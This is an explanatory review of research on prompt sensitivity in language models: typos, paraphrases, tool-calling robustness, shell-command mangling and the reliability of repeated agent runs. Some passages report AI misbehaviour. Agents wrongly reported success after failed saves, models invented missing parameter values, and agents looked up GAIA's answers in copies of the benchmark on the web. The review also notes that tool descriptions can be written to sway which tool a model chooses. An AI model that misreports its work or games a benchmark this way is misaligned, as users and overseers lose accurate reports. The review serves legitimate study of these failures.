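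Alkaeed concludes that such unpredictability is unacceptable in medicine, which is a strong claim to base on drops of 3 to 5 points. In the conclusion, Alkaeed also calls the decline a loss of accuracy, but the figures resemble the rates of valid responses, and a valid response can still contain the wrong diagnosis.

One of Alkaeed's examples is relevant to any interface that needs structured output. The prompt asked for JSON with a field named "answer". After a change of vocabulary, the model still chose the right diagnosis but named the field "My answer is", so a program that looks for "answer" would find nothing.

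The models in *Sense and Sensitivity* are newer, but two of them lost 13 points or more even where physicians' verdicts did not change. A later release date therefore does not guarantee stability. None of these studies includes a frontier model from 2026.

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues found that typos had milder effects than the 2025 results might suggest. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a small medical model, on classifying the sentiment of short posts, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes. In 24 comparisons with typos, performance improved in 4, fell by less than 5% in 11 and fell by more than 5% in 9. It never fell by more than half, even at the heaviest setting, which had far more misspellings than normal. These figures are averages, so they may hide changes in individual answers.

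### From a typo to different tokens

A misspelling such as "youneg" takes more tokens than the correct word because of how tokenizers build tokens. Many use *byte-pair encoding*, which starts with single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules. These rules come from counting which pairs occur most often in a large body of text. The table applies four such rules, invented for illustration, to "chest" and to a misspelling with an extra "f".

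| Step | "chest" | "chesft" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | c · h · e · s · t | c · h · e · s · f · t |
| Join "e" and "s" | c · h · es · t | c · h · es · f · t |
| Join "es" and "t" | c · h · est | c · h · es · f · t |
| Join "c" and "h" | ch · est | ch · es · f · t |
| Join "ch" and "est" | chest | ch · es · f · t |

The correct word becomes one token and the misspelling becomes four. The "f" separates "es" from "t", so the second rule no longer applies, and without "est" the last rule cannot apply either.

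The model has learned a vector for the token "chest" from many sentences about hearts, lungs and pain. The four fragments of the misspelling occur in many unrelated words, so the model has to infer the intended word from their combination and the surrounding text. It often succeeds, but its internal numbers still differ from those for the correct spelling. Capitals and stray spaces have a similar effect, since "CHEST" and "ch est" produce different tokens from "chest".

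### A first-order account of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, published in April, describe mathematically how such a difference affects the output. They treat the model as a function whose input is a vector of numbers and whose output is the log probability of a particular next token. Let $h_0$ be the *hidden state*, the vector that the model has computed at some layer from the original prompt, and let $h_1$ be the hidden state for the edited prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

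$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}\,(h_1 - h_0).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid h)$ is the probability of the next token $y$. The gradient $\nabla_h$ gives the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The formula multiplies each rate by the actual change in that number and adds up the results. It is "first-order" because it treats the function as a straight line near $h_0$.

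If one writes $\Delta h$ for $h_1 - h_0$, the right-hand side cannot be larger in size than

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert,$$

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. A small gradient or a small movement of the hidden state would therefore guarantee a small change in probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the upper bound still rose. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, the hidden states of images from the same class moved closer together through most of its layers.

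In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typos moved the hidden state further than changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved it least. They attribute this to the way typos break up tokens.

To test whether the movement causes the change in output, they copied the hidden state from one prompt into the model's run on the other and let the run continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without intervention. It fell to 1.66 with the intervention a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. This supports the causal claim, although copying numbers from one run into another would be expected to make the two more alike.

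The experiments show that small models represent equivalent prompts differently, and that bringing these representations closer together reduces the difference in output. They do not show that a large movement in representation always changes the output much, because the bound gives only the maximum change. The approximation is also reliable only for small movements, and a distance of 70 may be too large.

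### The link to the margin

Liu and Chu ask when two prompts give a token the same probability. With greedy decoding, a booking assistant or a triage system gives the same output as long as the same token stays the most probable at each step, even if its probability changes. Liu and Chu's approach extends naturally to the margin between the two most probable tokens, though they do not discuss it.

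In the logit formula $z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i$, the vector $h$ is the final hidden state, so the margin between tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by exactly

$$(w_a - w_b)^{\top} \Delta h.$$

Suppose that $a$ is 11 December, $b$ is 18 December and the margin is 0.1, and that the vectors have only two entries instead of thousands. Let $w_a - w_b$ be $(0.3, -0.2)$. If a typo in "Friday" moves the hidden state by $(-0.5, 0.1)$, the margin changes by $-0.15 - 0.02 = -0.17$ to $-0.07$, so greedy decoding picks the 18th. With an original margin of 3, the same typo would have left a margin of 2.83, and greedy decoding would still have picked the 11th.

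The direction of the movement matters as much as its size. An edit that moves the hidden state by $(2, 3)$ moves it seven times as far but changes the margin by $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, although the upper bound allows a change of 1.3. This may help explain why colourful language changed the advice to patients more than typos did, even though typos move the hidden state a long way in Liu and Chu's tests. Emotional wording may move it in a direction that affects how urgent the case seems.

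Joshi, Mehta and colleagues describe a case in which two labels were probably nearly tied. A model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, while the dataset's label was "digestive system disease". Both labels are reasonable. When an edit affected words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the dataset's label. This raised its accuracy score, although the model had not become any better at medicine.

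### When the wording is evidence

A model is sometimes right to respond to style. A doctor can learn almost nothing about a rash from extra spaces or lower case, but the uncertainty in "I think I've developed a rash" can be informative, because a patient who is unsure may have milder or less typical symptoms. "Oh god" may indicate severe distress. Changing the patient's gender can matter even when conditions such as ovarian cancer are excluded, since many other diseases are more common in one sex.

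Bayes' rule shows how much a style of wording should matter:

$$\frac{P(\text{serious} \mid \text{wording})}{P(\text{not serious} \mid \text{wording})} = \frac{P(\text{serious})}{P(\text{not serious})} \times \frac{P(\text{wording} \mid \text{serious})}{P(\text{wording} \mid \text{not serious})}.$$

If serious and harmless cases produce the wording equally often, the last fraction is 1 and the advice should not change. Suppose that one patient in five has a serious condition, and that these patients use hedged wording half as often as the others. Hedged wording then lowers the odds of a serious condition from 0.25 to 0.125, and the probability from 20% to about 11%. A clinic that sees everyone with a risk above 15% should give different advice to patients who hedge.

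This weakens some of the error figures from 2025. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues judged responses to every edited message against the advice clinicians had given on the original, so a reasonable response to new wording could count as an error. This objection hardly applies to edits that changed only spaces or capitals. For changes in tone, stronger evidence comes from the cases in *Sense and Sensitivity* where physicians' verdicts did not change, although a physician's confidence can shift without changing a yes-or-no verdict.

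Models can also give too much weight to how certain a statement sounds. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt presented outside opinions assertively, and advises users of that model to hedge.

### Cleaning the text first

One remedy is to clean up a message before the model receives it. If two versions become identical after cleaning, the model gets the same tokens for both, which removes prompt sensitivity between them. Ordinary code can remove repeated spaces and convert capitals to lower case, but even these steps can lose information. Lowercasing, for example, turns "Mg" (magnesium) into "mg" (milligrams).

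A spelling corrector can change "chesft" back to "chest", which is a single token. Correcting drug names is riskier. Hydroxyzine treats allergies and hydralazine treats high blood pressure, so a corrector that picks the wrong one replaces an obvious typo with a believable false statement. A corrector that checks each word against a dictionary also misses homophones, such as "heel" for "heal", because both are real words.

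Joshi, Mehta and colleagues found that missing words harmed performance more than misspelt ones. Removing words cut performance by more than half in 4 of 24 comparisons, while typos never cut it by that much. A cleaning step that deletes unrecognised words could therefore be worse than no cleaning.

Having a model rewrite the whole message is more powerful but harder to check. Alkaeed's method for replacing medical terms with equivalents changed "auscultation" (listening to the body) to "stethoscope" (the instrument). In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, GPT-4 turned 100 written cases into conversations and then into summaries. Students who read the summaries recommended self-management over 30% more often than those who read the originals, and tests or referrals 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the rewriting may have hidden relevant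 details, or that models may understand text written by other models better than people do.

Their prompt contains an example of lost meaning. The instructions rule out any change of content, but the sample summary turns "There's no mention of a family history of heart disease" into a statement that there is no such history, so a doctor who reads the summary has no reason to ask about it.

Rewriting does not necessarily restore accuracy either. In *The Medium is the Message*, typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7.5 points when the models worked from a GPT-4 summary and by 7.0 points when they worked from the original text. The researchers seem to have added the typos before GPT-4 wrote the summary. If so, accuracy still fell even though the rewriting had removed the misspellings.

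Joshi, Mehta and colleagues instead propose sending several slightly altered versions of a query and combining the answers, much as Subasic and colleagues did with a grader's verdicts.

The restaurant faces similar choices. Correcting "tabel for two next Firday" is fairly safe. A model that rewrites the request more freely may turn "next Friday" into "Friday 11 December", and the booking model then receives a request that no longer shows the customer might have meant the 18th. On another run, the rewriting model may produce the other date. It is safer to limit automatic cleaning to spacing and obvious misspellings, keep the original message alongside the corrected one, and ask the customer to confirm any change that affects the booking.

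## Reworded and misspelt requests to models that call tools

When a model calls tools, software acts on its output directly, so a misread word can lead it to reserve the wrong table, whereas a patient who gets odd advice from a chatbot can still question it. In tests of these models, performance drops moderately with typos and less with paraphrases. Some of the larger drops reported in early studies came from how the answers were graded. Adding similar tools to the model's list can lower performance more than rewording the request.

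### What the model receives and returns

A tool-calling model receives the request along with each tool's name, description and parameters (the named values the tool takes). It has to return one tool's name and a value for each required parameter. It doesn't receive the tools' code, so it has little other information for choosing between two tools with similar descriptions.

Suppose the restaurant's assistant can use `book_table` or `join_waitlist`, and the customer means Friday 11 December. The call can go wrong in several ways:

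| Difference | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No call | The model replies "Fridays are busy" | No booking |
| Wrong tool | `join_waitlist` | The customer waits for a table that was free |
| Missing argument | No number of guests | The software rejects the call |
| Different value | 2026-12-18 | A table in the wrong week |
| Same value, written differently | "7pm" instead of "19:00" | Depends on the software |

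Changing one word can determine whether a model calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) changed only the verb in programming requests to Qwen3-8B. Asking the model to "write" a function often triggered a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the function could produce a text reply. That difference is reasonable, since writing and discussing a function are different tasks. But the model's first token determines whether it starts a call or a text reply, so when the two are almost equally likely, a slight rewording can leave a user with text instead of a booking.

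*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on requests with missing information, extra information or values that needed converting. Missing information reduced accuracy the most, because models tended to invent the required value instead of holding back the call. Conversions also failed. One request was for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the tool needed coordinates. The sample answer gives correctly formatted coordinates for a point about 260 kilometres from the town.

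*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' reports of similar failures in real products. In one, the model called a nonexistent tool whose name contained a user's typo, and the program crashed. In another, the model responded to "summarise the document" by calling a search tool instead of the one that lists a document's contents, until the developers edited the tool descriptions. In a third, models copied the default value "1h ago" from a parameter's description into their calls, but the software could only read forms such as "-1h".

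### Typos and paraphrases in AgentRobustBench

Zhou and colleagues turned these reports into a benchmark. They took 199 requests from five existing benchmarks, all with known correct calls, and applied 22 kinds of change to them. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Nearly all the models ran at temperature zero, and a program with fixed rules graded their calls.

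Four of the changes affect only wording. GPT-4o-mini added two to four typos to each request, as in "Find teh type of gene mutaiton". GPT-5-mini paraphrased the requests, so the same example became "Identify the kind of gene mutation". It also reworded the descriptions of tools ("Retrieve a list" became "Obtain a list") and of parameters ("Name of the game" became "Title of the game"). The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with averages calculated from the published results for each model.

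| Change | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 7.7 | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| Paraphrased request | 2.1 | Gain of 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Reworded tool descriptions | 0.3 | Gain of 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Reworded parameter descriptions | 0.7 | Gain of 1.5 | 5.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are robust to changes of this kind, with losses under 5 points. That figure averages all four changes, including reworded descriptions, which had almost no effect, so it understates the effect of typos. With only 199 requests, the margin of error for a single model's loss is about 9 points either way, so the results cannot show which model is least affected. All 21 models did worse with typos, which is better evidence of an effect than any single model's loss, although they were all tested on the same misspelt requests.

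o4-mini lost the most from paraphrasing, falling from 70.9% to 62.3%. The paper does not explain this drop. It could partly be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a stronger model is less sensitive to wording.

The typo test probably understates the risk for a booking, because GPT-4o-mini was told not to change numbers, dates, names or technical terms when it added the typos. It could turn "table" into "tabel", but it was supposed to keep "Friday" and "seven", which determine the booking. It did not always follow these instructions, and one altered request contained "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith". A model that copied those spellings into its call could be marked wrong even though it had interpreted the task correctly.

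The other 18 changes alter the situation as well as the wording, so they do not measure prompt sensitivity. Adding a tool similar to the correct one, or one with the same name, typically lowered scores by 10 to 20 points. Misleading tool names, costs or response times lowered scores by about 40 points, and an error message after the first call lowered them by about 30.

Some of these larger losses reflect debatable grading. In the published example of an abbreviated tool name, the list contains both `mutation_type.find` and `mut_type.find`. Only the second is graded as correct, though nothing in the request favours it. o4-mini lost about 60 points on the two tests with abbreviated names, compared with 10 to 16 on the four similar tests without abbreviations. The error tests also require the model to try again, even after a message that its credentials are invalid or expired. Telling the user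 about the problem gets no credit, although it may well be the right response.

### Training on altered requests

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on altered examples, using an existing reinforcement learning method that rewards correct tool names and arguments. In one version, all of the nearly 4,000 examples contained altered wording, extra tools or misleading tool information. In another, about half did. The baseline was a public model trained by the same method on unaltered examples.

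Given the margin of error, the results do not show that the training reduced the effect of typos. The baseline lost 7.5 points to them, the fully altered version lost 4.0 and the mixed version lost 8.5.

Training helped more with misleading tool information, reducing the loss from 45.0 points to 33.1 in the fully altered version. Most of this gain seems to require training examples that contain misleading information. In a separate test, training only on altered wording and extra tools raised accuracy with misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%.

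The loss from error messages fell from 31.5 points to 23.1, although no training example contained an error message. The trained model gave up less often after an error. Retrying is useful when a service is briefly unavailable, but an assistant that repeats a booking call could make two reservations if the first call succeeded and only the confirmation failed.

### How much of the loss is strict matching

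In an earlier study, *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) reported a much larger effect of paraphrasing. They used a Llama model to paraphrase 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, and tested nine models. Accuracy fell by 8% to 19% of its original value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 91.5% to 84.5%, and Granite-3.1-8B, a small IBM model, from 94.5% to 77.0%.

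Many of the paraphrases changed values that the grader checked. One request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and its paraphrase said "Miami,FL". Models then entered "Miami, FL" as the location. The grader accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so it marked their calls wrong.

Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched values like this one, so Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor blame most of the failures on the grading. But they did not regrade the calls by meaning, and some mismatched values may have been wrong, so strict matching caused at most 70% to 90% of the errors. Llama-3.1-70B lost 14 points. If the same proportions apply to that loss and every mismatch was harmless, the real loss was about 1 to 4 points. The average loss in AgentRobustBench, where the paraphraser was instructed to keep names, numbers and dates, was 2.1 points, so the two studies'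 results may be closer than their headline figures.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, manually checked 13 failures that a repair method had left uncorrected in tests of three models. They judged 11 of them to be differences of format or phrasing, such as "AI" for "artificial intelligence". The sample is small and selected, because the repair had already removed most of the other errors.

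Whether a mismatch is harmless depends on the receiving software, as in the wider dispute over grading. One of the 11 harmless-looking differences was between "2023-11-10" and "11-10". A booking system that receives "01-08" in December has to infer the year, and if it assumes the current one, the date has already passed.

### When the tools change

Developers also change the tools themselves by renaming parameters, rewriting descriptions and adding functions, often without changing what the existing functions do. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this *interface drift*. They tested each change separately on 300 dialogues with Qwen3.5-9B.

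Descriptions with outdated examples or marketing language lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and renamed or reordered parameters lowered it by 0.7. One extra tool with an overlapping description lowered it by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all the changes together (5.0). Renaming is fairly harmless because every request includes the current tool list. If the restaurant renames `guests` to `party_size`, the request contains the new name when the model writes the call. Adding `hold_table` next to `book_table` is riskier because the model then has to choose which one matches the customer's request.

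When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added about three related tools to each list, accuracy also fell, by 1% to 8%, but less than it did with paraphrasing. The models chose the wrong function, called two functions instead of one or entered wrong values, and no single type of error dominated. Here too, some failures were mild. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model called a function that returns the whole league table. This was graded as an error because the expected function returns the team's position, although the table also includes it.

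However, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that certain edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models choose it over competing tools. The tests with small effects probably differed because one tool was usually clearly right and the edits were not designed to promote it. When two tools can do the same job, the model probably has little reason to prefer either, so a more attractive description can decide the choice. If an assistant can book through two rival reservation services, each has a reason to write such a description.

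Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested a repair step. Ordinary code checks the model's call against the tool list and reports errors, such as a missing field, so the model can correct them. If the call names no tool, the model first has to choose one. With the changed tools, the repair step raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the dialogues and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 requests from the Berkeley benchmark. Repeating the request without the error report raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The repair step used 33% more tokens on the dialogues and 47% more on the Berkeley requests.

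The benefit depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points when the tools changed, so there was little to recover. Llama 4 Scout often failed to name a tool even when asked again, and the repair recovered only 1 of its 11 new failures. The checker cannot detect a valid but wrong value, such as the date of the wrong Friday.

### Understanding a synonym without acting on it

In these tests the model could see every available tool from the start. An agent that has to explore may not yet know what the system calls the thing a user has asked for. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent uses text commands to open drawers and cupboards, read what they contain and move objects around.

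The researchers wrote 6,554 paraphrases of 226 instructions. "Put a book in sidetable", for example, became "put a novel in the end table". Success rates fell, with relative drops of between 21% and 52%. One 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for these tasks, dropped from 95.8% to 61.8%, which left it only slightly ahead of an untuned model twice its size. A few paraphrases are hints that even a person might not take as a request, such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book". But the fine-tuned models failed mainly because paraphrases replaced an object's name with a synonym.

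The 7-billion-parameter models usually completed fewer than 20% of tasks worded with synonyms, even though they could still usually match a synonym to the right object. When Kim and colleagues showed them the complete list of object names and asked which one matched, they were right nearly 80% of the time, and fine-tuning made almost no difference.

The failure occurred after the agent had found the object. Fine-tuned agents took the object at more than 90% of the steps where they could see it if the instruction used the simulator's own name, but at only 20% to 56% if it used a synonym. Kim and colleagues attribute this to incomplete information. An agent looking for a "novel" that finds a "book" cannot tell whether the book is the right object or whether something labelled "novel" is still in a closed drawer. Fine-tuning on fixed instructions probably adds to the problem, because the name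 in the instruction always matched the label in the room during training.

Their remedy works outside the model. A small program represents each word as a vector and measures the distance between the word in the instruction and every label seen so far:

$$\delta(w_1, w_2) = 1 - \cos\bigl(E(w_1), E(w_2)\bigr),$$

where $E(w)$ is the vector for word $w$. A small distance indicates related meanings. The program also estimates how likely the closest label is to remain the best match once the agent has searched the remaining containers. As that likelihood grows, the program becomes more likely to replace "novel" with "book" in the instruction. This raised success with synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 points, and the 7-billion-parameter model's overall success from 61.8% to 77.4%, without any further training.

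A booking assistant could have the same difficulty if a customer asks for a table "on the terrace" and the restaurant's software calls that area "patio". If "patio" appears only in search results, a small model may keep looking for a terrace. Listing all the areas in the tool's schema makes the task easier, because the model can match the customer's word against a complete list.

### Calls that change after the model has written them

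Even a correct call may be altered before it reaches the intended program. Coding agents often write commands for a *shell*, a program that runs typed commands. Several pieces of software handle each command before it runs, and any of them can reinterpret its quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 47,828 shell commands from six developers using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Windows. They then replayed the commands through the same software, with a harmless program at the end that reported what it received.

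Claude Code's tool for Bash, a common shell, changed 902 of roughly 32,000 commands, or about 3%. All 902 were among the 7,491 commands most at risk, which contained embedded blocks of text, doubled backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. The rate in that group was 12.0%. The changes happened because of how the tool started Bash on Windows. On Linux, Claude Code's commands arrived as written.

The software cut off very long commands, which caused an error. It also merged doubled backslashes into single ones, usually without causing an error. Of 663 commands with merged backslashes that ran before the researchers installed a fix, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action without reporting an error.

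Other products had different faults, and all ten that Yang and colleagues examined changed some command on at least one system. An older version of PowerShell, a Windows shell, can remove double quotes from the values it passes to another program. In one test with that version, 13 models had to save code with a message containing quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 runs the agent wrongly reported success.

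These failures are easy to blame on the model, even when the surrounding software caused them. Of the developers' commands, 426 failed because a program could not parse them, but 306 of those were valid when the model wrote them. The error message still pointed to the model's text, so the agent might rewrite a correct command. When the researchers gave another model the records of 102 failures, it attributed 97 to the agent's model. Human annotators, helped in some cases by evidence from running the commands, traced 56 to the surrounding software.

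Yang and colleagues' repair sends the command by a route that the faulty software does not reinterpret. For Claude Code, it writes the command to a file and has Bash read the file, which adds about 4 milliseconds. If no safe route exists, it refuses to run the command. In replays of 173 benchmark tasks that had failed after a command changed, 137 succeeded with the repair.

These changes are the same each time a given command runs, but they can still make a model look inconsistent, because it may write equivalent commands differently on different runs. Suppose the restaurant's assistant makes bookings by running a command through that older version of PowerShell, and it chooses 11 December on two runs. On the first run, it puts the details in a file, and the booking succeeds. On the second, it puts the JSON directly into the command, PowerShell removes the quotation marks, and the booking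 program cannot read the date. To find the fault, the developer has to compare the command the model wrote with what the booking program received.

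## Agents given the same task five times, and in other words

An agent that books a table may make a dozen tool calls. Testing single calls does not show whether the customer ends up with the right table, or whether the same request would succeed again tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested whole tasks. They gave 15 models the same tasks several times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions.

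### Two benchmarks, five runs and five rewordings

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026. Each worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and a program compares the agent's short answer with the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a customer simulated by another model and changes bookings through tool calls. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26.

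Each agent attempted every task five times. The group set the temperature to zero where it could, which leaves rounding effects on shared servers as the main source of randomness in a model's output. The reasoning models kept their default settings. The runs also differed in other ways, because a simulated customer may phrase a reply differently and web pages change. The results therefore describe the agent, customer and tools together, not the model alone.

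GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For example, one version of a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The group also made tools fail, changed the format of data and asked the agents how confident they were, bringing the total to twelve measures.

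### Scoring repeated runs

*Outcome consistency* is the extent to which repeated runs of one task all succeed or all fail. If a share $p$ of the runs succeed, the variance of the results is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. The score subtracts the variance, as a share of that maximum, from 1:

$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has $p = 0.8$ and scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

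A customer may care more about the chance that every run succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the airline tasks, calls this pass^k, where $k$ is the number of runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 0.8, five independent runs all succeed with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. This is close to 0.36 only by coincidence. An agent that always fails has an outcome consistency of 1 but a pass^k of 0.

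The true rate is unknown, so the τ-bench paper estimates pass^k from $c$ successes in $n$ runs as

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. Four successes in five give an estimate of 0 for $k = 5$, since the only set of five includes the failure. For $k = 2$, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.6. These estimates are crude for a single task but correct on average over many.

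| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | Score under the preprint's formula | Estimated chance that two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third column shows a mistake that the group corrected after publishing a preprint. For $K$ runs, the original formula used a version of the variance that divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$, and compared it with $p(1-p)$. The result was negative for every task with mixed outcomes, and the software rounded negative scores up to zero. In Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, outcome consistency ranges from 30% to 75%. Under the old formula, those figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. They are still informative but cannot be compared with scores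 from the corrected formula.

The corrected score tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its runs will sometimes agree by chance, so its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.5 with two. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

### Results for 15 agents

The group publishes current results in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. This means two attempts at the same task ended differently about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

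Prompt robustness, which is accuracy on the reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals and capped at 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the lowest score had an accuracy of 52.8%, so rewording would have reduced it to roughly 40%. Among the leading models, losses were mostly small on τ-bench, but several lost more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of tool calls however it is worded, whereas rewording a research question can lead an agent to run a different web search and find different pages.

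The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two recent Gemini models. These models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors. The group had discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers, for example in copies of the benchmark on the web, and had blocked the routes it knew of.

Two further measures compare the agents' actions in two runs. One compares how often each type of action occurred, and the other compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the restaurant's agent looks up the customer, checks for free tables, and then books one, but on the next run checks for tables before looking up the customer. Each action occurs equally often in both runs, so the first measure gives 1. Turning one sequence of three actions into the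 other takes two edits, so the second gives 0.33.

All 15 agents scored higher on frequency (0.77 to 0.90) than on order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and attribute it to weak planning. Part of the gap is built into the measures, because a change in order alone lowers only the order score. Many such changes are harmless. An agent can look up the customer and the tables in either order, but it should not cancel an existing booking before checking that another table is free.

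Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The group attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that a weak model fails the same tasks every time.

### What the scores hide

That second reason exposes a weakness in outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.80. On GAIA's hardest questions, some agents became more consistent, probably because they nearly always failed. An earlier version of the test software could not open spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that needed one and would have been counted as perfectly consistent on those tasks. A booking assistant that always chooses 18 December for customers who mean the 11th would also score 1.

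Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents on 50 tasks, found that GPT-5 was consistent but wrong on 19 tasks and Llama 4 on 33. The agents tended to write the same faulty fix on each run in these cases. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found more variety among failures in customer service tasks. On one measure of similarity, pairs of successful runs averaged 0.95 and pairs of failed runs averaged 0.40. The failed runs were still far from random, and agents sometimes repeated a plan that did not work.

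Prompt robustness has a different weakness. It compares average accuracy, so it can miss changes in individual outcomes. Suppose an assistant handles requests 1 to 8 correctly out of ten, and after rewording handles requests 3 to 10 correctly. Accuracy is 80% both times and prompt robustness is a perfect 1, although the outcome changed for four customers in ten. This probably happened with the agent in the tracker that had the highest prompt robustness, 0.96, since it also had the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55. When an agent's results vary this much between identical requests, a stable average is little help in predicting the outcome for any one customer.

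A better test would count the tasks whose outcome changes and correct for ordinary variation between runs, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for models that act as graders.

Some of the rewordings also change the task. Another published version of the Eiffel Tower question mentions France and asks directly for the population of Paris. The original required the agent to identify the country and its capital, so this version removes two steps. Easier versions like this would make agents look more robust than they are.

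The measure of how well agents cope with tool failures is probably too lenient as well. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 10% of the injected faults, affecting 2% of all calls, would have reached the agent. Most agents scored close to 1 on this measure, which raises their overall reliability score and leaves that score little room to improve over time.

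### How errors add up over a long task

Agents vary more than single calls do partly because a task has many steps. If each of $N$ steps is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, all of them are correct with probability $p^N$. At 99% per step, a five-step booking succeeds 95% of the time and a 20-step task 82%. The success rate falls below half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

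*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once a model is accurate enough, small improvements per step greatly increase the length of task it can finish. By the same formula, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the task a model can finish half the time from 69 steps to 693.

Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. They can notice and correct a mistake, so a wrong step need not ruin the task, but they can also build on a mistake, such as a wrong date. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. Later steps may be harder, so the figures do not prove that earlier errors caused the decline.

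Evidence from tasks of different lengths is also hard to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success, so 80% would become 64%. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

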